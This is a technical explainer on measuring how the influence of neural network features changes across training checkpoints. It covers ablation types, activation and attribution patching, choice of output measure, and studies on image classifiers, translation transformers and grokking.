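# Ablating Internal Features at Successive Training Checkpoints to Measure How Their Influence Changes

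## What ablation measures and how checkpoints are compared

Ablation tests what a part of a neural network contributes to its output. Researchers disable the part, rerun the network on the same inputs, and record how much the output changes. To see how this effect changes during training, they repeat the measurement on checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals, and plot the size of the effect against training time. A rising curve suggests that the model has come to depend more on the part, while a falling curve suggests that it depends on the part less or that something else now does the same work.

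Whether either reading is correct depends on choices that seem minor at a single checkpoint, such as which value replaces the disabled part and which output number is used to measure the effect. The choice of output number alone can determine whether a part's measured influence doubles or halves between the same two checkpoints.

### From tokens to scores

Some of this work concerns image classifiers, but most of it uses transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier positions to later ones. The layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP),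 a small feed-forward network whose units are called neurons, also adds to the stream but processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, one score per possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

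Since the parts add to a common stream, a part's direct push toward one token over another is a dot product. Let $u_+$ and $u_-$ be the unembedding vectors of the correct and the wrong token, and let $v_i(x)$ be what head $i$ adds to the stream at the last position on input $x$. Then

$$s_i(x) = v_i(x)\cdot(u_+ - u_-)$$

gives the head's contribution to the logit difference, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses this quantity to rank heads, with the warning that it need not equal the effect of removing them. The final rescaling isn't linear, and later layers respond to what the head wrote. Only an intervention captures both.

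Heads and neurons are units that the architecture supplies. A feature, in the sense used here, is a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks some property of the input, and it may or may not coincide with one of those units. It may be a direction: a vector $d$ of length one, such that $d\cdot h$ gives the strength of the feature in an activation $h$. Or it may be an entry in a learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

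$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is a dictionary entry, $f_i(x)$ its strength on this input (zero for most entries), $b$ a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. For Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, their dictionaries had 64 entries for every dimension of the activation, and the error still held between 1% and 15% of the variance.

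Dictionary entries are attractive because people can more often say what they track. Marks and colleagues also found that they gave more compact explanations. On subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 entries and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the dictionary's advantage, since a single error term is a whole vector and can contain a lot of information.

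### What goes in the place of the missing part

A network can't run with a hole in it, so every ablation puts some value where the part's own activity was. With $a(x)$ for that activity on input $x$, the usual replacements are:

| Ablation | What replaces the activity |
|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[a(x')]$, the average over a set of inputs |
| Resample | $a(x')$, for an input $x'$ drawn at random |
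| Counterfactual | $a(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a near-copy of $x$ without the relevant fact |
| Optimal | the constant $a^*=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x[L(M(x,a),M(x))]$ |
| Directional | $h-(d\cdot h)\,d$ in place of the activation $h$ |

In the row for optimal ablation, $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary output, $M(x,a)$ is its output with the ablated part held at $a$, and $L$ is the distance between them.

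Replacing an activation with zero is the easiest form of ablation to apply but the hardest to justify. A neuron that sits near 5 on every input carries no information about the input, yet setting it to zero disturbs all later layers. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the activation with its average. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled than zero ablation because an activation of zero has no special meaning. However, the average can be a value that never occurs, such as 5 for a neuron that is always either 0 or 10. Resampling inserts a value that the neuron takes on another input, but that value may be inconsistent with the network's other activations on the current input.

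Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Their optimal constant carries no information about the input, so it deletes as much as zero or mean ablation does, and any extra damage under those methods must come from spoofing. They tested this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect under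 zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation, so most of the effect the usual methods measured on this task came from spoofing.

The ranking of parts varied less between ablation methods than the effect sizes did. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation and found rank correlations of 0.59 for zero, about 0.83 for mean and resample, and 0.91 for optimal. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who only wants a list of important heads, but less so for a training curve, which tracks effect sizes, because the spoofing component may not stay constant as the model changes. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of a visual model whose connections follow a map of biological neurons, treats zero, mean and counterfactual replacement as tests of distinct causal questions. A training curve should use the same one at every checkpoint.

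Directional ablation removes an activation's component along one direction and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. A later layer could write the same direction back into the residual stream, so *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) projects it out at the input, midpoint and output of every layer. The study also ablates a direction that had failed its earlier validation test. If removing that direction had changed behaviour too, the intervention would have been disturbing the model generally.

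Even at a single checkpoint, a large ablation effect can show that heads matter to the model without showing that they matter to a particular task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) zero-ablated each of a model's 144 heads, picked the five with the largest effects on one part of the data, and tested them on the rest. Their average effect was larger than that of 1,000 random draws of other heads, including draws matched by layer (p = 0.001 in each case). But when the study compared effects on the target task with effects on unrelated arithmetic, the five heads had only a weak advantage over random heads (p = 0.078), and a weaker one in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

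### Removing one dictionary entry

Dictionary features need extra care because the autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact. If a researcher replaces the activation with the reconstruction minus entry $i$ and compares the output with that of the untouched model, the replacement has removed both the entry and the whole error term $\varepsilon(x)$. The error term can easily be the larger of the two. It can also differ between checkpoints, since an autoencoder may fit some checkpoints better than others, in which case the curve partly tracks the quality of the autoencoder.

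Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating the error as a part of the model in its own right. To remove entry $i$ they leave the error where it is:

$$x_{-i} = x - f_i(x)\,v_i = \sum_{j\neq i} f_j(x)\,v_j + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

The intact run then is the original model, and the ablated run differs from it by exactly one entry. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, take the other way out and drop the error from both runs. With $z$ for the list of entry strengths, $D$ for the decoder that turns them back into an activation, $e_i$ for the unit vector that picks out entry $i$ and $\phi$ for the rest of the model, they measure

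$$\phi\big(D(z - z_i e_i)\big) - \phi\big(D(z)\big)$$

Both differences isolate the entry. The first has an advantage for comparing checkpoints, because the second measures the entry inside a slightly damaged model, and the amount of damage can vary between checkpoints.

An average over all inputs can make a specific effect look negligible. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined ten entries at layer 9 of GPT-2, each active mainly when one particular name was the right answer. Removing an entry lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where that name was the answer and did almost nothing on others. Removing up to fifteen selective entries together lowered the mean logit difference over the test set only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the share of correct answers from 100% to 98.4%. An average can also hide effects that cancel out. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, Hoang and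 colleagues removed the same entry in many contexts and found that the resulting changes in the logits seldom lay along one shared direction.

### Patching, necessity and sufficiency

Activation patching replaces a part's activity with the value it takes on a chosen other input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The first is on a clean prompt $x$, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations. The second is on a corrupted prompt $x'$, "The Colosseum is in". The third is on the corrupted prompt again, with one part forced to its clean value. If $m$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the patching effect is

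$$P = \frac{m(x' \mid a = a(x)) - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. The stored value can also come from another model, for instance a different checkpoint of the same run.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction denoising, and it tests whether a part's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The opposite direction, noising, puts the corrupted value into the clean run. Like ablation, it tests whether the part is necessary for the behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if A and B both work. Corrupting either A or B breaks the answer, but restoring only one of them in a corrupted run doesn't fix it, because the other is still wrong. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, and corrupting either one alone does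 no harm.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised model. When two or more parts carry the same information, patching any single one can flip the decision even though ablating any single one does not. The paper ablates weights rather than activations, but the logic is the same.

Redundancy of this kind can arise during training and change the ablation effects measured across checkpoints. If one head performs a function alone at an early checkpoint and a second head has learned the same function by a later one, the ablation effect of the first head falls, although its own output may not have changed. Some networks also compensate only after the ablation, through self-repair, in which other components' contributions change and recover part of the output. A falling effect is therefore evidence that the network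 depends less on the component when all the others are intact, but poor evidence that the component itself has become less active. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change behaviour, is closer to a test of sufficiency and doesn't establish whether the model normally relies on that direction.

### The same measurement at many checkpoints

The basic design is short. For a feature $f$ at checkpoint $t$, the ablation effect is

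$$\Delta_f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[m_t(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[m_t(x \mid f\ \text{ablated})\big]$$

where $m_t(x)$ is an output measure, such as the logit difference, that is higher when the model does better. A positive value means that the feature supported the right answer, a negative one that the model does better without it. Much of the literature calls the same quantity the indirect effect, and signs vary. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use the log-probability of the wrong token minus that of the correct one and subtract the intact value from the ablated value. The two reversals cancel, so a positive number means the same thing there. Using log-probabilities instead of logits makes no difference to the measure either, because the softmax total drops out of the subtraction.

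The design needs checkpoints, and few research groups can afford to train a large model to get them. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, are open model series with intermediate checkpoints that anyone can download. Bayazit and colleagues chose Pythia for its frequent early checkpoints, OLMo for its long training run (to 3 trillion tokens in their experiments) and a third series, BLOOM, for its many languages. Because the tokenizer, data mixture and training objective stay the same within a series, differences between checkpoints reflect the course of training, unlike differences between two separately built models.

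Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss changes that happen early in training. A course page from the Bau Lab, an interpretability group, recommends 8 to 15 checkpoints with logarithmic spacing, for example at steps 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and so on. In Bayazit and colleagues' data, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on a grammar benchmark rose from about chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, out of 286 billion. Ten evenly spaced checkpoints would have put the first one at about 29 billion tokens, well after the rise.

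The prompts, the position of the ablation and the type of replacement should stay the same at every checkpoint. If the ablation replaces a feature's activity with its mean, that mean must come from the checkpoint being tested. Even then, the same procedure may remove more activity at one checkpoint than at another.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* compares only questions that the model answers correctly both with and without the ablation. This rule is sensible for one model, but applying it separately at each checkpoint would change the test set during training, because an early checkpoint answers only the easy questions correctly. Using the same questions at every checkpoint and reporting results for all of them avoids this.

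### Following a feature whose position moves

An attention head, such as head 7 in layer 5, keeps the same index at every checkpoint, even if its function changes. A direction or a dictionary entry has no fixed index, so the researcher can either freeze it, fitting it at one checkpoint and ablating that same vector at all the others, or refit it with the same procedure at every checkpoint. Freezing shows when that particular vector began to matter, while refitting shows when the model began to depend on whatever best represents the property at the time.

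Freezing the direction fails if the model keeps the information but moves it to a different direction. Suppose later layers read a property along a direction $u$, and the frozen direction $d$ lies at an angle $\theta$ to it. To a first approximation, projecting out $d$ removes only $\cos^2\theta$ of the contribution, or half at 45 degrees and a quarter at 60. Ablating a direction fitted at the last checkpoint would therefore show a rising effect over training even if the model relied on the property equally throughout.

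McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared separately trained copies of Pythia-70M and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. A dictionary fitted to one copy reconstructed another worse than a constant guess would, until a single fitted rotation aligned the two. McCann reports that checkpoints of one run also differ by a rotation. If that rotation were fully random in the model's 512 dimensions, a frozen direction would capture on average 1/512 of the contribution. Directions presumably move much less between neighbouring checkpoints, and a researcher can check this by fitting the rotation between them.

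Refitting at each checkpoint avoids this problem, but each fit is noisy and may settle on a different pattern, so the curve may combine the effects of different patterns. The risk is especially serious with dictionaries because, as Bayazit and colleagues point out, separately trained autoencoders produce separate feature spaces whose entries have no direct correspondence. They address this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. For a single direction, a simple safeguard is to run the experiment with both a frozen and a refitted direction. If the frozen effect rises and the refitted effect stays flat, the more likely explanation is that the representation moved.

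### Estimating effects from gradients

Exact ablation takes one run per part, per prompt, per checkpoint. With 500 prompts and 20 checkpoints, ablating 144 heads requires 1.44 million runs, and ablating a dictionary of 16,384 entries, the size Bayazit and colleagues used, requires about 164 million. Many checkpoint studies therefore estimate the effects from gradients and confirm only a few of them by exact ablation.

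The simplest estimate is attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a fast linear approximation to activation patching. The gradient of the output measure with respect to an activation gives the effect of a tiny change. Attribution patching assumes that the same slope holds all the way from the real value $a$ to the replacement $\tilde a$:

$$\hat\Delta_f = \nabla_a m(a)\cdot(a - \tilde a)$$

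Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this number for every part of the model at once. Integrated gradients relaxes the assumption by averaging the slope at $N$ points on the straight line between the two values:

$$\hat\Delta_f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla_a m\big(\tilde a + \alpha_k(a-\tilde a)\big)\cdot(a-\tilde a)$$

Here the $\alpha_k$ are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. If only one part moves at a time, the sum converges to the exact effect as the number of points increases. Marks and colleagues used ten points. The method takes a lot of compute in large models. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that a head-by-head version with ten points takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of eight billion parameters or more.

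*AtP* (2024) describes two ways attribution patching can make important parts look unimportant. In one, an attention pattern has saturated, so its gradient is close to zero even though a large change would matter. In the other, positive and negative effects cancel. Zhang and Wang measured the error across models and tasks, and trace most of it to the curvature of everything downstream of the part. On the five most important components, attribution patching was off by between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching. Integrated gradients reduced the error substantially in some cases (from 18% to 3% on indirect object identification in GPT-2) but only slightly in others (from 69% to 64% on factual recall in Pythia-410M).

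The error in attribution patching may change during training, which could distort a training curve, whereas a constant error would have little effect. McCann compared attribution patching with real mean ablation on the final checkpoint of a Pythia-70M run. The correlation was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small. Integrated gradients with 32 points reached a correlation of 0.98. In a toy transformer trained on bracket matching, the attribution patching estimates correlated negatively with the true effects in three of five trained copies.

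McCann's explanation is that gradients become small and noisy near the end of training, while the linear error would be negligible at the start. If that is right, attribution patching could show influence falling late in training while the model's true reliance grew. But the evidence is limited. The Pythia comparison has six data points, each from ablating an entire layer block, which is a very large change. Both tests used converged models, so the estimate's accuracy early in training is inferred. Marks and colleagues, working with dictionary features in a model of the same size, found the estimate accurate except in the earliest layers, where it was too low. The estimate seems fairly reliable for small interventions but not for large ones.

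A few exact measurements can correct much of this error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that attribution patching tends to misestimate a given component in the same direction on many prompts of one task. They ran real patching on a small set of prompts, took each component's average error, and added it to the estimates for the remaining prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. If the error changes during training, a correction fitted at one checkpoint won't suit the next, so the exact measurements have to be repeated at each checkpoint. The estimate must also use the same replacement as the ablation it approximates. In *FlyHack*, gradient scores built for zero ablation still identified the important connections under other replacements, but the sizes of the scores were mostly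 uninformative.

### Absolute, relative and probability measures

Suppose the researcher has exact effects for a well-matched feature. Ablating it lowers the average logit difference from 1.0 to 0.6 at checkpoint A and from 4.0 to 3.2 at the later checkpoint B. If we consider only the two candidate answers, a logit difference of $m$ gives the correct answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. For simplicity, we treat each average as the logit difference on a single prompt.

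| Measure | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, intact and ablated | 1.0, 0.6 | 4.0, 3.2 | |
| Absolute effect | 0.4 | 0.8 | doubles |
| Share of the intact difference | 40% | 20% | halves |
| Two-way probability, intact and ablated | 0.731, 0.646 | 0.982, 0.961 | |
| Drop in two-way probability | 0.085 | 0.021 | falls by three quarters |
| Change in accuracy | none | none | none |

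Measured in logits, the feature's influence doubled. Its share of the total fell, however, because what remains after the ablation grew faster, from 0.6 to 3.2. Removing the feature at B also barely changes the probability of the right answer, because the model already assigns that answer a probability near 1. Papers that each truthfully reported a different one of these rows could leave readers with opposite impressions of whether the feature's influence rose.

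Heimersheim and Nanda argue for logit differences because the residual stream is a sum, so a component can readily add one logit but can't readily multiply the difference by 1.5 or add 20 points of probability. They note that the same two-logit increase can be worth 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting level. This argument is good within one model but weaker between checkpoints, because the logit scale itself may change. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities, partly because absolute logit scales often differ from model to model. The same concern applies to distant checkpoints of one model.

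Dividing the effect of ablation by the intact value corrects for scale. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses such a measure, the fractional decrease in logit difference. But the ratio becomes unreliable when the intact value is small or the output crosses zero. In TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) recorded an effect of 108% at a layer where the ablated prediction had changed sign, and attributed the figure to the instability of the ratio. The same problem can occur at early checkpoints. If the intact logit difference is 0.05 and ablation shifts it by 0.10, the result is a nearly meaningless share of 200%.

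Bayazit and colleagues use "relative" in another sense. Their relative indirect effect divides the size of a feature's effect at one checkpoint by the sum of the effect's sizes at all the checkpoints compared. In the example, B would score 0.8/(0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.67, and the feature would count as belonging more to B, even though its share of the logit difference halved. The score also doesn't depend on the effects' overall size, so effects of 0.004 and 0.008 would give about 0.67 too.

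Probabilities can hide a component's effect because they cannot go below 0 or above 1. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability could miss a head in GPT-2 small that works against the correct answer. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted runs, so the head could not lower it enough to stand out, but the logit difference revealed the head's effect. Similarly, the probability of the right token has little room to fall at an early checkpoint where it is near 0, and little room to rise at a late checkpoint where it is near 1.

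The absolute measure has its own bias, toward showing a rise. A nonspecific disturbance that removes a tenth of the model's logit difference would lower it by 0.1 at A and 0.4 at B, only because the difference is larger at B. Researchers can estimate this part of the effect with a matched control, in which they ablate random features of the same number, size and location at each checkpoint. If the controls in the example lowered the logit difference by 0.1 at A and 0.4 at B, the effect beyond them would be 0.3 at A and 0.4 at B, a rise of one third instead of a doubling.

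## Image classifiers and translation models ablated epoch by epoch

Researchers were repeating ablations during training by 2018, before open checkpoint series such as Pythia existed. These early studies removed units defined by the architecture, usually by setting them to zero. The units were attention heads in translation models and channels in image classifiers. A channel is the output of one learned filter at every location in the image, and the classifier papers also call it a unit or a neuron.

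Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, zeroed more and more units in random order and plotted accuracy against the share removed. The more units a network can lose while staying accurate, the larger the area under this curve. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the area began to shrink when the loss on new images began to diverge from the loss on the training images. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the area and the test loss had a rank correlation of −0.73 during training. Growing dependence on individual units was therefore a sign of overfitting in these networks, so a rising ablation effect needn't mean that a network has learned something useful.

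Zeroing a channel in their convolutional networks did less damage than replacing it with its mean. The likely reason is that these channels can't go below zero and are exactly zero on many inputs, so zero is an ordinary value for them. Li and Janson later found the reverse in GPT-2, where zeroing did more damage than using the mean.

### When translation heads stopped being interchangeable

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) first tested a large English–French transformer after training, removing the encoder's 96 self-attention heads one at a time. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. Only eight removals changed the score significantly, and half of those improved it.

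To remove many heads at once they needed a ranking. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a mask $\xi_h$, equal to 1 for an intact head and 0 for a removed one, and measured how sensitive the loss $L$ was to the mask:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

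Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output. This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement, except that they took the absolute value before averaging, so a head that helps on some sentences and hurts on others doesn't score near zero. They also rescaled the scores within each layer.

Michel and colleagues trained a smaller German–English model with six layers and eight heads per layer. At every epoch (one pass through the training data), they pruned heads in steps of 10%, lowest score first, and divided the pruned model's BLEU by the intact model's BLEU at the same epoch. In epochs 1 and 2, BLEU fell roughly in proportion to the share of heads removed, regardless of their scores. From epoch 10 onward, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original BLEU. They concluded that most heads are about equally important at first, and that the important ones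 become distinct from the rest early in training but not immediately.

A proportional decline could also mean that the score ranks heads badly at the start. Pruning in random order at each epoch would have helped separate the two explanations. McCann's argument that gradient estimates are most accurate early in training supports the authors' interpretation, although removing a tenth of the heads at once is a large change for any linear estimate to approximate.

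Later measurements in language models are consistent with these results, though they are not ablations. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) estimates how much of an attention layer's output the model could already have predicted from the layer's input. In a GPT-2 trained from scratch, this redundancy rose from 0.52 at 10,000 steps to 0.72 at 300,000. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) picked the 36 heads of a 124-million-parameter model whose attention patterns varied least between inputs. Of the heads they picked a quarter of the way through training, 30 or 31 were still on the list at the halfway point. This suggests that differences between heads settle early, although low variance isn't the same as low importance.

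### Selective units and important units

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the ones the network relies on. Let $\mu_{max}$ be a unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ its average activity on all other classes. The class-selectivity index is

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

It runs from 0, for a unit equally active on every class, to 1, for a unit active on only one. A channel whose activation averages 3 on pictures of buses and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. Later papers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a unit is never active.

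A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity index and the damage from ablating it was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where most of the negative correlation came from early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that explaining networks by their most selective units may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy but objected to the choice of measure. In a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, they removed one channel that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing more selective channels tended to do less damage overall but more damage to the worst-affected class.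 Both can be true because large losses in a few classes barely change an average over 365. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports similarly targeted damage in an audio model, where zeroing class-specific neurons affected classification more than zeroing random ones.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised an objection to all of these experiments that changing the output measure doesn't answer. Ablating a unit in a finished network shows how the network behaves without a unit it trained with, but not whether it needed to develop selective units in the first place. Redundancy between units can also hide how important selectivity is.

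They therefore controlled selectivity during training by adding the term $-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$ to the loss, where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index over the network. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, a mild penalty reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A smaller network on CIFAR-10 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity was close to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested. They also checked whether the penalty had merely moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, and found that the most selective linear combinations had become less selective too.

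### Class-selective channels over ninety epochs

By 2020 the evidence suggested that networks develop many selective units but then depend little on them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for an explanation in the training process. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and computed every channel's selectivity index at each epoch. The network has four successive blocks of layers, numbered 4 to 7.

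Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks about a fifth of the way through the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in blocks 4, 5 and 6, settling between roughly 0.2 and 0.4, but stayed at around 0.7 in block 7, the block next to the output.

Ranadive and colleagues removed each block's channels progressively, either from the most selective downward or in random order. They rescaled accuracy at each epoch to make the curves comparable, and summarised each curve by the area under it. In blocks 4 and 6, removing the most selective channels first did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, while the damage from random removal stayed about the same. The trend was weaker in block 5. In block 7, selective channels mattered more than random ones throughout training.

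This result is narrower than the claim that selective units are important early in training. In blocks 4 to 6, random removal did more damage than selective removal at every epoch. The selective channels were closer to an average channel's importance early in training than later. The rescaling also makes the damage relative to each epoch's accuracy, so damage in percentage points could follow a different trend. The flat curves for random removal partly address this concern, because they make it unlikely that the early network was simply more fragile.

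Even in this narrower form, the time series changes the dispute, because a selective unit can have been useful earlier in training even though Morcos and colleagues were right about finished networks. Ranadive and colleagues call the remaining selective channels vestiges of early training. That is plausible, but block averages can't show that the channels selective at epoch 90 are the same ones that were selective at epoch 1. Their explanation of the early peak is also tentative. Early and late blocks have similar activity in the first epochs, so later layers may be able to pass on crude class signals from earlier ones almost unchanged.

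They note that the pattern may not carry over to language models, where other kinds of neuron seem to behave differently. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed neurons that have close counterparts in separately trained models. These neurons became more common between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps, and in the deeper layers over 90% of them persisted from one checkpoint to the next. Having a counterpart may also be a better guide to importance than class selectivity. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) zeroed 2,672 such neurons out of 36,864 in a finished Pythia model, which did far more damage than zeroing equally large random sets matched by layer.

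### Needed by the model, needed by training

Ablating a unit at a checkpoint tests whether the model relies on it at that point in training. Researchers have to remove or suppress the unit during training, and then let training continue, to find out whether training depended on it. Ranadive and colleagues did this by applying Leavitt and Morcos's penalty at a high strength ($\alpha=-20$) to blocks 4 to 6 only.

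| When the penalty was on | Accuracy compared with normal training |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onward | Clearly lower, and still lower after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | About the same |
| First four epochs only | Lower at first, recovered by about epoch 20 |

They conclude that selectivity is critical during the first epoch. Starting the penalty at epoch 1 instead of epoch 0 made a striking difference, since a single epoch without it was enough to protect the network afterwards. However, the last row of the table is evidence against a strict critical period, because a network that missed the early peak caught up once the penalty was removed. All the runs are consistent with a weaker claim, that training needs some period without the penalty, but not necessarily at the start. A run with the penalty on, then off for an epoch, then on again would distinguish between the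 two claims.

The penalty may also do more than remove selectivity. In the early epochs, networks trained with it predicted a few classes too often, and so did networks trained to be more selective. A strong extra loss term may disturb a randomly initialised network whatever it penalises. Weaker penalties did much less harm. At $\alpha=-1$, starting the penalty at epoch 0 made little difference, which agrees with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that mild suppression is harmless or even helpful.

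Translation models show the opposite pattern, as a finished network depends on heads that it could have been trained without. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) kept training an English–Russian model while they pruned it. Removing 38 of its 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15, and the heads with recognisable linguistic roles were pruned last. In *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, Behnke and Heafield (2020) had less success using the same code on English–German, where removing 67% of the heads lowered BLEU by 4.3.

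Behnke and Heafield's own method pruned much earlier. They trained a Turkish–English model for 12,000 batches and saved it, trained it a little further, removed the eight heads with the least concentrated attention, and reset the remaining weights to their saved values. After repeating this enough times, they trained the reduced model to completion. It lost about 0.1 BLEU on average with up to three quarters of its heads removed. They call the 85–90% that Michel and colleagues retained "quite poor", but the two results measure different things, because Michel and colleagues did not train their model further after pruning it.

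Behnke and Heafield also report that a model trained with the reduced layout from the start did worse than the pruned one. The extra heads may therefore have been useful early in training, perhaps only because they gave a larger pool from which to pick heads with lucky starting weights.

Li and colleagues measured how much the timing matters. They took the quarter of heads with the most constant attention patterns and fixed each pattern at its average, so the heads still moved information, but where they moved it from no longer depended on the input. When they did this between 25% and 60% of the way through training, the finished model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next token) was about 0.7% higher than normal. At 75% the increase was 0.9%, and after training had ended it was 8.2%. Only the last figure is an ordinary ablation effect, with all other weights left as they were. Models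 that kept training after the patterns were fixed performed almost as well as normal, so the 8.2% increase doesn't by itself show that a model needs these heads to respond to the input.

Further training doesn't always repair the damage, and selectivity doesn't reliably predict when it will. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) zeroed neurons that responded to particular grammatical roles in pretrained models, then fine-tuned the models to identify those roles. Removing the neurons for expressions of time lowered accuracy on time by 2.4% to 4.9% at every model size, while removing those for location or manner made almost no difference. In the medium-sized model, removing the neurons for the agent (who performs the action) improved recognition of agents by 14.4%.

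## Small transformers whose algorithm is known

In the experiments on image classifiers and translation models, researchers removed heads and channels without knowing what they computed. In small transformers trained on artificial tasks, researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm, or design the task so that they know exactly which part of the input matters at each stage. They can then ablate one known step of the computation, which makes a change in the ablation's effect much easier to interpret.

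### Modular addition and grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap round at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The input is "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. The model has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Every training step used all the training pairs, so one epoch is one step. They also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

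Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. At around epoch 10,000, test accuracy rose to almost 100%, although the data and training settings hadn't changed. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Accuracy alone can't show whether the network was building the general solution throughout the period of low test accuracy or found it suddenly at the end.

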